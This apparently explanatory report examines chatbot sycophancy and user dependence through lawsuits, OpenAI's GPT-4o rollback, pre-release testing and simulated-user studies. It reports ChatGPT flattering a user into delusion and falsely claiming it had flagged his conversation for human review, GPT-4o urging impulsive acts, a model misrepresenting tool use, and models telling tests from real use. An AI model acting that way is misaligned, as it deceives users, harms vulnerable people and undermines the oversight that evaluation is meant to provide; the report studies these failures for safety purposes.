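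In May 2025 ChatGPT persuaded a user named Brooks that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness and that the conversation lasted 300 hours and contained more than a million words. Google's Gemini chatbot helped him stop believing these claims. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

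For this analysis Adler used classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness". Adler ran the classifiers afterwards, and it is unclear whether OpenAI was using them on live conversations at the time. He told Nolan that the signal was disconnected from the rest of OpenAI's safety process, while Landymore notes that OpenAI had not said it used them at all. The analysis therefore shows that OpenAI had a tool that could have detected the pattern, but not that the company ignored a warning.

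Agreement is common in ordinary conversations, and without knowing how often the classifiers flag those, we can't tell how unusual figures such as 85% are. Blocking every agreeable reply would also remove a lot of harmless help. Brooks's case stands out because the agreement hardly let up for about a month, which a system can detect only by adding up its results over time. Counting hours of use, without processing the text at all, might also have worked, since 300 hours in a month is about ten hours a day.

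Brooks also reported the problem to OpenAI himself, so no classifier was needed to detect it. Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that Brooks first asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely replied that it had done so and that the conversation was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such function. Brooks then wrote to the support team about a "severe psychological impact", and the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. When he asked for someone from the safety or legal team, he got a general message about chatbots' factual errors and the thumbs-down button. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, and again the team did not engage with the details.

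Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, since it receives an enormous number of questions and many of its support staff are not equipped to help people in crisis. He recommends that it improve staffing, actually use the safety tools, and gently prompt users to start new chats, partly because safeguards can weaken in long ones. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress and begun to encourage breaks during long sessions.

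Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Orlins, a Manhattan public defender whose newsletter is openly critical of OpenAI, gives the figures from their complaint in *Objection*. The parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If so, even a 90% threshold would have produced 23 alarms on his account. The system would have detected the danger, and the failure would lie in what OpenAI did with the flags.

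OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* describes a court filing in which the company attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of the product and argues that he broke its terms of service. In the filing, OpenAI also cites his statement to ChatGPT that he had begun to have suicidal thoughts at 11, years before he used it. OpenAI told PolitiFact that the lawsuit included selective portions of his chats that needed more context, and that it had given the court the full transcripts under seal. According to Orlins, the company also argues that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. If both sides' numbers are right, much of the dispute is about whether a response that is adequate for a first warning is still adequate after a hundred warnings.

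The figures about the flags remain allegations because the case is still open. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' suit and one by Brooks among the cases. On 1 December 2026 the families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

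LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports a newer suit, brought by parents whose son died by suicide in April 2026. They allege that over three months ChatGPT steered him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism. They also allege that, 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI could flag such conversations but did not alert them. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. It would not be sensible for a filter to block those words. If the family's account is right, a filter that scores single messages would probably have missed much of the philosophical discussion, but it could have caught the direct question.

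### What filters are still good for

Filters are well suited to urgent questions like that one because they work within seconds and can cover every conversation. Monitoring that looks for a trend over several weeks would come too late for someone in immediate danger. Filters are also the right tool for the rare reply that could do serious damage by itself, such as advice to stop taking a heart medicine. In both cases, the warning sign is in a single message, so the filter can detect it without a record of earlier ones. Someone still has to decide in advance what happens after an alarm and who takes over when the same user sets off another.

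A filter's scores can also be useful when none is high enough to trigger it. A company that stores them can count how often a user receives flattery or reassurance and notice when the number rises. Such a count is only a reason to look further for dependence or loss of judgement. After twenty reassurances, the chatbot could ask the woman whether she has spoken to her friend, and her answer would probably be more informative than the twenty scores.

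## What a test before release can and cannot show

A pre-release test can stop a bad update before it reaches most users, which monitoring after release cannot do. In April 2025, however, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well on most of its pre-release tests, and had to withdraw it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes intended to help the model make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

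The update generally did well on benchmarks, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. It had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few testers' impressions, despite the users' favourable reactions, and it chose to release it.

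The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI spent the weekend watching early use and feedback, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

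More test users would probably not have prevented this. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and they did. A larger trial with the same measures would have measured their approval more precisely without testing for sycophancy. A harmful model can even score better on such measures, because users who become dependent on it may come back more often. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and planned an optional "alpha" phase for users to give feedback before a release.

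Users found the fault within three days of ordinary use, which supports monitoring after release, but they found it that quickly because it was conspicuous. Anyone who received absurd praise for a bad idea could see the problem in a single reply. If the update had instead made people slightly less willing to make their own decisions each week, the effect would have been too small to notice in three days, and OpenAI might have replaced the model several times before anyone could notice it.

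### How many trials a rare harm needs

Even a test with the right measure can miss a harm because it is rare. Suppose each user has a probability *p* of coming to harm, independently of the others. The chance that a test with *n* users contains no case at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

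If no cases occur in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate, *p*, is about 3/*n*. This follows from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. A test on 1,000 users with no cases therefore cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would be 3.6 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

The same formula gives the number of users a test needs. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one user in 6,000, a developer needs about 3 × 6,000 = 18,000 users. With 1,000 users, the chance is only about 15%.

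For a cumulative harm, one trial is a person's whole history with the chatbot, so 18,000 messages from 100 people are much closer to 100 trials than to 18,000. To get 18,000 trials of a harm that takes three months to develop, the developer has to follow 18,000 people for three months. The test would also need a comparison group, since people who don't use chatbots also lose friends and confidence.

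A developer who knows which situations are risky can test fewer users by sampling from those situations instead of at random. Suppose 1% of users are in situations that account for all the cases. An overall rate of 1 in 6,000 is then 1 in 60 among them, so 180 of these users are enough. The developer multiplies the rate in this group by 1% to estimate the overall rate. But if half the cases occur among the other 99% of users, the test misses them and the estimate is half the true rate. A developer can easily place someone who writes about suicide in the risky group, but will find it much harder to place a woman who asks about a friend every evening, because her messages look like everyone else's.

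### Replaying real conversations

Developers can partly avoid guessing where the risks lie by testing a new model on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts off everything after one of the user's messages, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release.

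OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a study that used about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the study's method usually predicted the direction of the change correctly. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's benchmark of difficult prompts, the method was right in 12 of 13 cases and the benchmark in 7. The method's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

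Some errors were far larger. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but they found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, the replay method did about as well as a forecast that assumed no change from the previous model. It beat that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and the preregistered test showed no advantage.

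Replaying conversations also makes a test harder to recognize, which matters because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from the usual evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the replayed ones.

With a suitable grader, this method would probably have caught the flattery in GPT-4o, since flattery shows up in the next reply. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. By the same formula as before, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

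The more serious problem for cumulative harm is that only the last reply comes from the new model. The user wrote all her messages in response to the old model, so the method cannot show how she would react to the new one, let alone how she would change over three months. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve forecasts of the model's misbehaviour, but a test of dependence would have to forecast changes in the user.

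### The case for longer tests

If tests are too short, they can be made longer. This is the main alternative to monitoring people after release, and its advantage is that a harm found in a test can still be prevented. Ibrahim and colleagues propose "interactive evaluations", which follow an exchange over several turns or occasions and examine both the model's replies and the effect of the exchange on the person.

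The tester first chooses a realistic situation, including what the user wants and how she uses the chatbot. One example is a person who relies on an empathetic model for mental-health support and puts off getting professional help. The same model might not cause this problem for someone who uses it to edit a report.

Next, the tester writes down how the model might affect the user. In this example, training might make the model more empathetic, which might lead the user to trust it more, and that trust might lead her to postpone seeing a therapist. The tester therefore varies the model's empathy and measures the user's trust and whether she makes an appointment. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend combining questionnaires, such as an established scale for regret about decisions, with observed behaviour, such as how often people follow the model's advice.

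The tester must also decide how to involve real people. Controlled studies can measure an effect directly, but they are expensive and somewhat artificial. Records of real chats are realistic and plentiful, but companies rarely share them and they seldom show what caused what. Simulated users, usually language models playing a person, cost little and can be put through situations that would be unethical to try on a child. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that simulations can misrepresent people, especially those from marginalised groups.

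Their proposal also contains perhaps the best argument for relying on tests. Once experiments with people have linked a pattern in the replies to an effect on users, developers can search for the pattern alone. Suppose a three-month trial found that people see less of their friends when a chatbot offers itself as a replacement. Developers could then check every new model for such offers in an afternoon, without repeating the trial. This would make long studies much more useful, but only if the link still holds for new models and different users, which someone would have to check from time to time. Ibrahim and colleagues themselves point to medicine and the car industry, which study their products before and after release.

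A three-month trial on people also delays a release by three months, and its result applies to the version they used. A company that may replace a model after a week, as OpenAI did with GPT Sol, will either test the effects of its models after release or look for a faster substitute for such trials.

### Tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI has chosen short tests that target the replies most likely to encourage dependence. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced one for "emotional reliance". (A system card is a company's published report on a model and its safety tests.) A grading model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% for the August version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to 97.6% for the version released on 3 October.

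This is a large improvement, but part of it may come from OpenAI building the test around conversations that its existing models handled poorly. A new model would probably do better on those conversations even if it were no better overall, because some of the earlier failures were bad luck. Luck is unlikely to explain most of a gain this big. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

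Later system cards have kept and extended such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance as one of six categories of tests for users under 18. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI trained Astra not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It ran these tests with and without safety information carried over from other conversations, and Astra improved on all of them as well.

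OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds a forecast, based on replayed conversations, that unacceptable replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% of turns to 0.02%. This forecast is closer to an estimate for ordinary traffic than a score on hard cases is, but OpenAI used a lenient significance test and did not correct for the number of categories it compared.

Nobody can combine these results into a trend for emotional reliance since 2025. OpenAI says its policies, graders and test cases change, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. The tests also measure only whether a reply follows the rules. To find out whether a higher score means fewer users become dependent, researchers would have to give people models with different scores and then measure their dependence.

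### Thirty simulated days

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a long test that used simulated users instead of people. Six models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini-3.1-pro, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B-A22B and MiniMax-M2.5) acted as companions to children, teenagers and young adults for a simulated month. The researchers defined 24 risks, six for each of four age groups, and gave each risk three simulated users with low, moderate or high psychological vulnerability. Each of the 432 trials (6 models × 24 risks × 3 users) covered 30 days, for a total of 12,960 simulated person-days.

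They call the system TSJ, for Theater-Stage-Judge. A day in it goes roughly like this:

1. A language model drafts three possible events for the day, and an algorithm that mixes the user's current state with chance picks one.
2. Another language model plays the user. It receives an inner monologue, the topic of the day and the three most relevant memories, and talks to the companion for up to seven turns.
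3. A further model reads the conversation and adjusts the user's psychological state. The state consists of variables such as loneliness or separation anxiety on a scale from 0 to 1, and each can move by at most 0.2 a day.
4. GPT-4.1 grades the companion's behaviour from 0 (a clear danger) to 4 (safe and helpful for that age). If the grade is 1 or lower, it also searches earlier days for replies that may have led to the problem, and takes one point off each day it finds.

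The models' average scores were lowest for young adults. They averaged 1.92 on supporting a user's autonomy and 2.06 on helping her connect with other people, where a score of 2 means that a reply breaks no rule but is vague or evasive. GPT-4o and Qwen3 did worse with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones, perhaps because open distress triggers safeguards and subtler signs do not. The grading seems reasonably sound, since GPT-4.1's scores on 100 episodes agreed well with those of three experts (weighted kappa 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

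Shen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that short tests overestimate safety and that a stable estimate takes about 20 days, or 140 turns. They base this on a curve showing, for each day, the percentage of trials whose average score so far is at least as high as their Day 1 score. The curve starts at 100% because the two scores are the same on Day 1. By Day 30 it falls to between 37.5% (MiniMax-M2.5) and 55.6% (GPT-4o), with an average of 47% across the six models. Only 1.39 percentage points of that fall come after Day 20.

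But the curve would look much the same if the companions never got worse. If scores only fluctuated from day to day around a constant level, the first day's score would be about as likely to lie above the later average as below it. About half the trials would then end up below their first-day score, and 53% did.

The gradual fall and the levelling off need no deterioration either. Take an invented companion that scores 3 on half of all days, 2 on a quarter and 4 on a quarter, at random and without any trend. The curve can be calculated exactly:

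| Day | Trials at or above their Day 1 score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 30 | 53% |

The curve starts high because whole-number scores often tie, and ties count as no decline. With more days, the average is less likely to equal the first score exactly.

Even MiniMax-M2.5's 37.5% could arise this way. If a companion scores 4 on 70% of days and 1 on the rest, nearly every trial that starts with a 4 will eventually drop below it, leaving only the 30% or so that start with a 1. A companion that usually does very well therefore looks bad on this curve, because a trial that begins with the top score can only go down. Some of the results fit this explanation. GPT-5 had the highest average safety of the six models but the second-lowest figure on Day 30. For young children, only 17% of trials on reinforcing social norms kept their first-day level, although Shen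 and colleagues list this among the models' more robust areas.

The companions may still have got worse. A test for this could take each trial's daily scores, before any backward corrections, shuffle their order many times and recalculate the curve each time. If the real curve lay well below the shuffled ones, the decline would be genuine. Without such a check, the 20 days may only be how long random variation takes to average out, and 20 unrelated one-day tests might do that just as well. The low scores for autonomy and social connection are the more useful result because they do not depend on the curve.

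### Whether simulated users change as people do

Even a real decline in these scores would apply only to simulated users. In TSJ, a language model determines each evening whether the user has become lonelier or more attached. The simulation can therefore show how a companion treats a child who is becoming dependent, but not that a real child would become dependent. Shen and colleagues present TSJ as a way to probe for risks and do not claim that its users represent a population.

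Several studies from 2026 compare simulated users with real ones, and most of them find that the simulated users are too easy to deal with. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave seven simulators the tasks that people had brought to chatbots in 1,000 real conversations. People wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Six of the simulators averaged between 309 and 2,102, and the seventh, which was trained on real chats, averaged 90. Simulated users also gave more praise and revealed more about their lives. This matters for a test of dependence, because a simulated lonely user may volunteer that she has stopped seeing her friends, a warning sign that a real user might never mention.

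*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were so cooperative that the AI systems succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of the simulated users' turns contained polite expressions such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of the human turns.

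A simulated user's manners are fairly easy to adjust with better instructions. For a harm that builds up through agreement, the user's reaction when the chatbot agrees or disagrees with her matters more. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined this reaction in 1,777 real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Of the real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

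The simulator's replies depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a belief that a grading model judged to be wrong, the simulator objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulator explained why it was mistaken.

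A simulated version of the woman with the nightly question might do the same. If the chatbot agreed that her friend had betrayed her, the simulated woman might point out that there was little evidence for this, and the spiral would end on the second evening. A test with such users would make a sycophantic chatbot look safer than it is. A test can also make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is, since the personas in TSJ were designed to bring out particular risks and may get into trouble more readily than most people would.

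Huang's result does not hold for every simulator. GPT-6.1 Sol and two Claude models came closer to matching the difference between challenge and endorsement seen in real users, though all three pushed back too often overall. Language models also did the labelling, and one of two alternative graders found almost no gap between the GPT-6 Luna simulator and real users. Huang mentions a study by Kirk and others that found similar effects in people and their simulated twins. It therefore seems best to check each simulator for the reaction that a test depends on.

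These comparisons cover single conversations or, in Huang's case, a single reply. They don't show whether a simulated user changes over a month as a person does. To test that, researchers could give two chatbots to volunteers for a month, simulate the same month with counterparts of those volunteers, and measure dependence in both groups. The simulated users would have to match the volunteers' average dependence. They would also have to show about the same difference between the two chatbots, since a developer wants to know which version is safer.

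Until then, a bad result from a simulated month is more informative than a good one. If a simulated teenager writes something a real one could plausibly write, and the companion replies that it is the only friend she needs, the developer has found a fault and can fix it, even if the rest of the month was unrealistic. A month without such replies is reassuring only to the extent that the simulated teenager behaved as real ones would.

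## User dependence and how to measure it

User dependence, as defined earlier, is a need that is hard to reduce and harms the user, so measuring it requires data about users. Most available studies measure the need, and far fewer measure how hard it is to reduce or the harm it does.

### Heavy use without dependence

A translator who uses a chatbot for six hours a day is a frequent user. If she would work much more slowly without it, she also relies on it. She may enjoy talking to it and even be attached to it, meaning that she feels close to it and would be sad to lose it. But she isn't dependent if she shuts her laptop at six, sees her friends and spends a three-week holiday without it.

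Her brother talks to the same chatbot for forty minutes a night, a ninth as much as she does, but he fits the definition of dependence. He has tried to stop three times, because the conversations keep him awake and he has begun to arrive late for work.

Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that many people who start with practical tasks turn to a chatbot for social and emotional support within days, often without intending to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that this incidental support can affect where people look for help the next time. Someone who gets used to telling a chatbot about her bad days may tell her friends less. This pattern could plausibly lead to dependence, though many people will stop before that point.

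*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user who felt sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". This person clearly relies on the chatbot for support, but we can't tell from the remark whether using it made them lose friends, because they may have had no one else before they started.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from an activity, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction a person can keep wanting something while enjoying it less and less. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette that he expects to find unpleasant.

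The warning sign of dependence is that a user's wanting rises while their liking falls, so a researcher has to measure both at least twice. Suppose two people rate a chatbot from 0 to 100 after their first evening with it, and both give 70 for liking and 40 for wanting. Four weeks later, the first gives 80 and 50, while the second gives 55 and 60. Only the second shows the warning sign, and a researcher could not have predicted this from the first evening's ratings, which were the same for both people.

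Continuing to want a chatbot while enjoying it less does not prove dependence. Excitement fades in most marriages while attachment deepens, and a runner may enjoy February less than June and still want to go out. In both cases, people get something lasting in return. A study of dependence should therefore also check whether users benefit from the chatbot and whether they can stop using it.

### Four weeks with a warm or distant model

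In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in a randomised trial. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with users, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, or showing a personal interest in them.

The researchers varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations while it processes text. They computed the vector from thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, so that adding it makes warm replies more likely and subtracting it makes distant replies more likely. They then multiplied it by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to get five strengths. At 0, the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as usual. Users could not easily undo the setting. When simulated users asked for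 a different manner, the steered model's score on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 points, compared with about 4 points for models that had only a written instruction.

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, representative of the country by age, gender and race, and 1,820 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five strengths, a subject (personal and emotional topics or UK policy) and a model with or without memory of earlier sessions. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated it after each conversation and answered questions about attachment every Friday. Another 1,506 people had a single session and filled in a survey a month later. The researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, so comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are weaker evidence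 than comparisons within the trial.

The table compares people who had the two relationship-seeking strengths with people who had the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful the model was, month's average | +0.2 points (not significant) |
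| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The warm model's advantage in engagement shrank by 62%. Its rating fell by 0.17 points per session while the distant model's rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like the distant model. First-session ratings, which resemble the quick ratings used in training, overstated the later appeal of warmth almost threefold.

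To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues relied mainly on participants' ratings, from 0 to 100, of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions. But most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access for good, which is naturally sadder than a break for the weekend. The gap between the warm and distant versions also widened by a little under 3 points between the first Friday and the last, although the evidence for this is borderline (*p* = 0.045). The trial is therefore good evidence that a warmer model makes people more attached, but weaker evidence that the attachment keeps growing.

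Attachment and appeal both peaked at a strength of 0.5. At full strength, people liked the model less and were less attached to it, perhaps because its claims about its feelings put them off. A company that tones down a very effusive chatbot to reduce attachment could therefore increase it. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, and the median 2025 model scored 0.28, not far below the peak.

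The researchers added a test that did not rely on self-reports. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the model or leave at once for the same pay, and 44% stayed to say goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in that group. Some participants were surely just being polite. The most distant version also received many goodbyes, and overall the warm and distant versions did not differ significantly.

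Using the warm model for four weeks made no measurable difference to emotional or social health compared with using the distant one. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which is consistent only with very small average effects. People felt slightly better right after talking to the warm model, but this effect faded over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

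Memory had no detectable effect on the model's appeal or on health, even though participants clearly noticed it. They did regard a model with memory as slightly more of a friend (3 points) and said that AI seemed more conscious (4.5 points).

Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. They found that 23% liked the model less over time but wanted it more, which they describe as a sign of dependency forming. This figure needs caution because any change counted, however small, and random drift alone would have put about a quarter of people in this group. The comparison between versions is more useful. One more person fell into the group for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a distant one. The difference rose to one for every 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model were compared with people who discussed policy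 with a distant one.

### What assigned conversations leave out

The participants spent about 100 to 200 minutes with the model in a month. Allan Brooks, discussed in an earlier section, spent 300 hours talking with ChatGPT in a similar period, roughly a hundred times as long.

The researchers set the schedule and paid participants to keep to it. Participants who came to want more conversations could not have them, and those who wanted fewer had a financial reason to continue, so nobody could try to cut down and fail. Five to ten minutes a day is also too little to displace much sleep or time with other people. The trial therefore measured signs that people needed the chatbot, but it could not measure the difficulty in cutting down or the harm that would turn this need into dependence.

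The trial also sampled the general adult population, so it can't show what happens to teenagers or to people in a crisis. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites research finding that distressed and isolated users of Replika, a companion app, could form attachment bonds with it. An average over 2,000 adults could easily hide a strong effect on a few such people. Everyone in the trial talked to some version of the model, so the main results compare one chatbot with another and don't show how either compares with no chatbot.

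### Studies of ChatGPT users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and let them continue for as long as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, practical or the participant's choice). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

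The study detected no significant effects of the assigned version or topic. Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more tended to end up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, whichever group they were in. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues divided the same participants into tenths by total usage time. The heaviest users had statistically significant rises in dependence and problematic use, and a significant fall in socialising.

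These two findings are very different kinds of evidence. The study assigned the engaging voice at random, so a clear difference between the groups would have suggested that the voice caused it. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may use ChatGPT more and also be lonelier by the fourth, even if ChatGPT has no effect on him. Or he may become dependent first and use it more as a result. Heavy use and dependence would be correlated in both cases.

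An early summary of the trial by Phang and colleagues reported differences between the versions, including less dependence among voice users than text users, after adjusting for time spent. This adjustment is risky because participants spent longer with the voice versions. If the version affects how long people talk, comparing only people who talked equally long no longer fairly compares random groups. The revised abstract by Fang and colleagues reports no significant effects of the conditions.

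Fang and colleagues' result does not contradict the one from Kirk and colleagues. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to make the model anything from deliberately cold to openly affectionate, a larger contrast than the one between Fang and colleagues' versions of ChatGPT. They also had about 800 people on each side of their main comparison, while Fang and colleagues had roughly 330 for each version. Fang and colleagues' measure was closer to dependence than a single question about sadness.

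Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial, and those who left may have responded differently from those who stayed. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so any increase in the first few days became part of the baseline. On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks but also socialised less. The trial had no group that did not use ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot or the time of year caused these changes.

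Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use of ChatGPT. They ran classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode for up to three months. For each user with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations with emotional cues, such as pet names. The trend was flat or falling for most users and rising for a small group.

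This is some evidence against the idea that heavy use generally escalates. But people entered the group on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users, and someone picked on an extreme day will often be closer to normal afterwards, which may explain some of the falling lines. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the rising lines were caused by the chatbot's behaviour or by events in the users' lives.

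Their survey of 4,076 users is consistent with the conversation data. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, even among the heaviest users. Those who did had more conversations with emotional cues.

### Loneliness over a week and over a year

Other experiments have found that chatbots make people less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than YouTube, a journal or a task-oriented assistant did, and about as much as a conversation with a stranger. Feeling heard seemed to explain the effect. In a six-week study, students with a wellness companion ended with better emotional and general well-being than students without one.

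In another study from the same review, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which probably helped.

These benefits are compatible with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found no health benefit. The student study compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while the trial compared a warm chatbot with a distant one. If both kinds relieved loneliness equally, the trial's main comparison would show no difference.

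Users can benefit from a model and still become dependent on it, just as people may become dependent on a painkiller because it works. A week-long study that measures only loneliness will record the relief but miss any later difficulty in stopping.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. The study was observational, so the researchers did not assign anyone to use the platform more or less.

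People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. They also used chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more. Sustained use of this kind was associated with lower well-being. Time spent with other people in person accounted for most of this association, since heavier users spent less time with others, and people who did so had lower well-being.

The effects were small. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and one standard deviation less time with other people went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.024 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on a hypothetical scale with a standard deviation of 15 points.

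Zhang and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with chatbots displacing human company. But they measured human company and current chatbot use in the same follow-up survey, so it is unclear which changed first. Almost two thirds of the original participants also did not return for the follow-up.

Encouragingly, 108 of the 439 users who returned to the survey, about a quarter, had stopped using Character.AI. The survey did not establish how many of the others had tried to stop.

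### Measures and their blind spots

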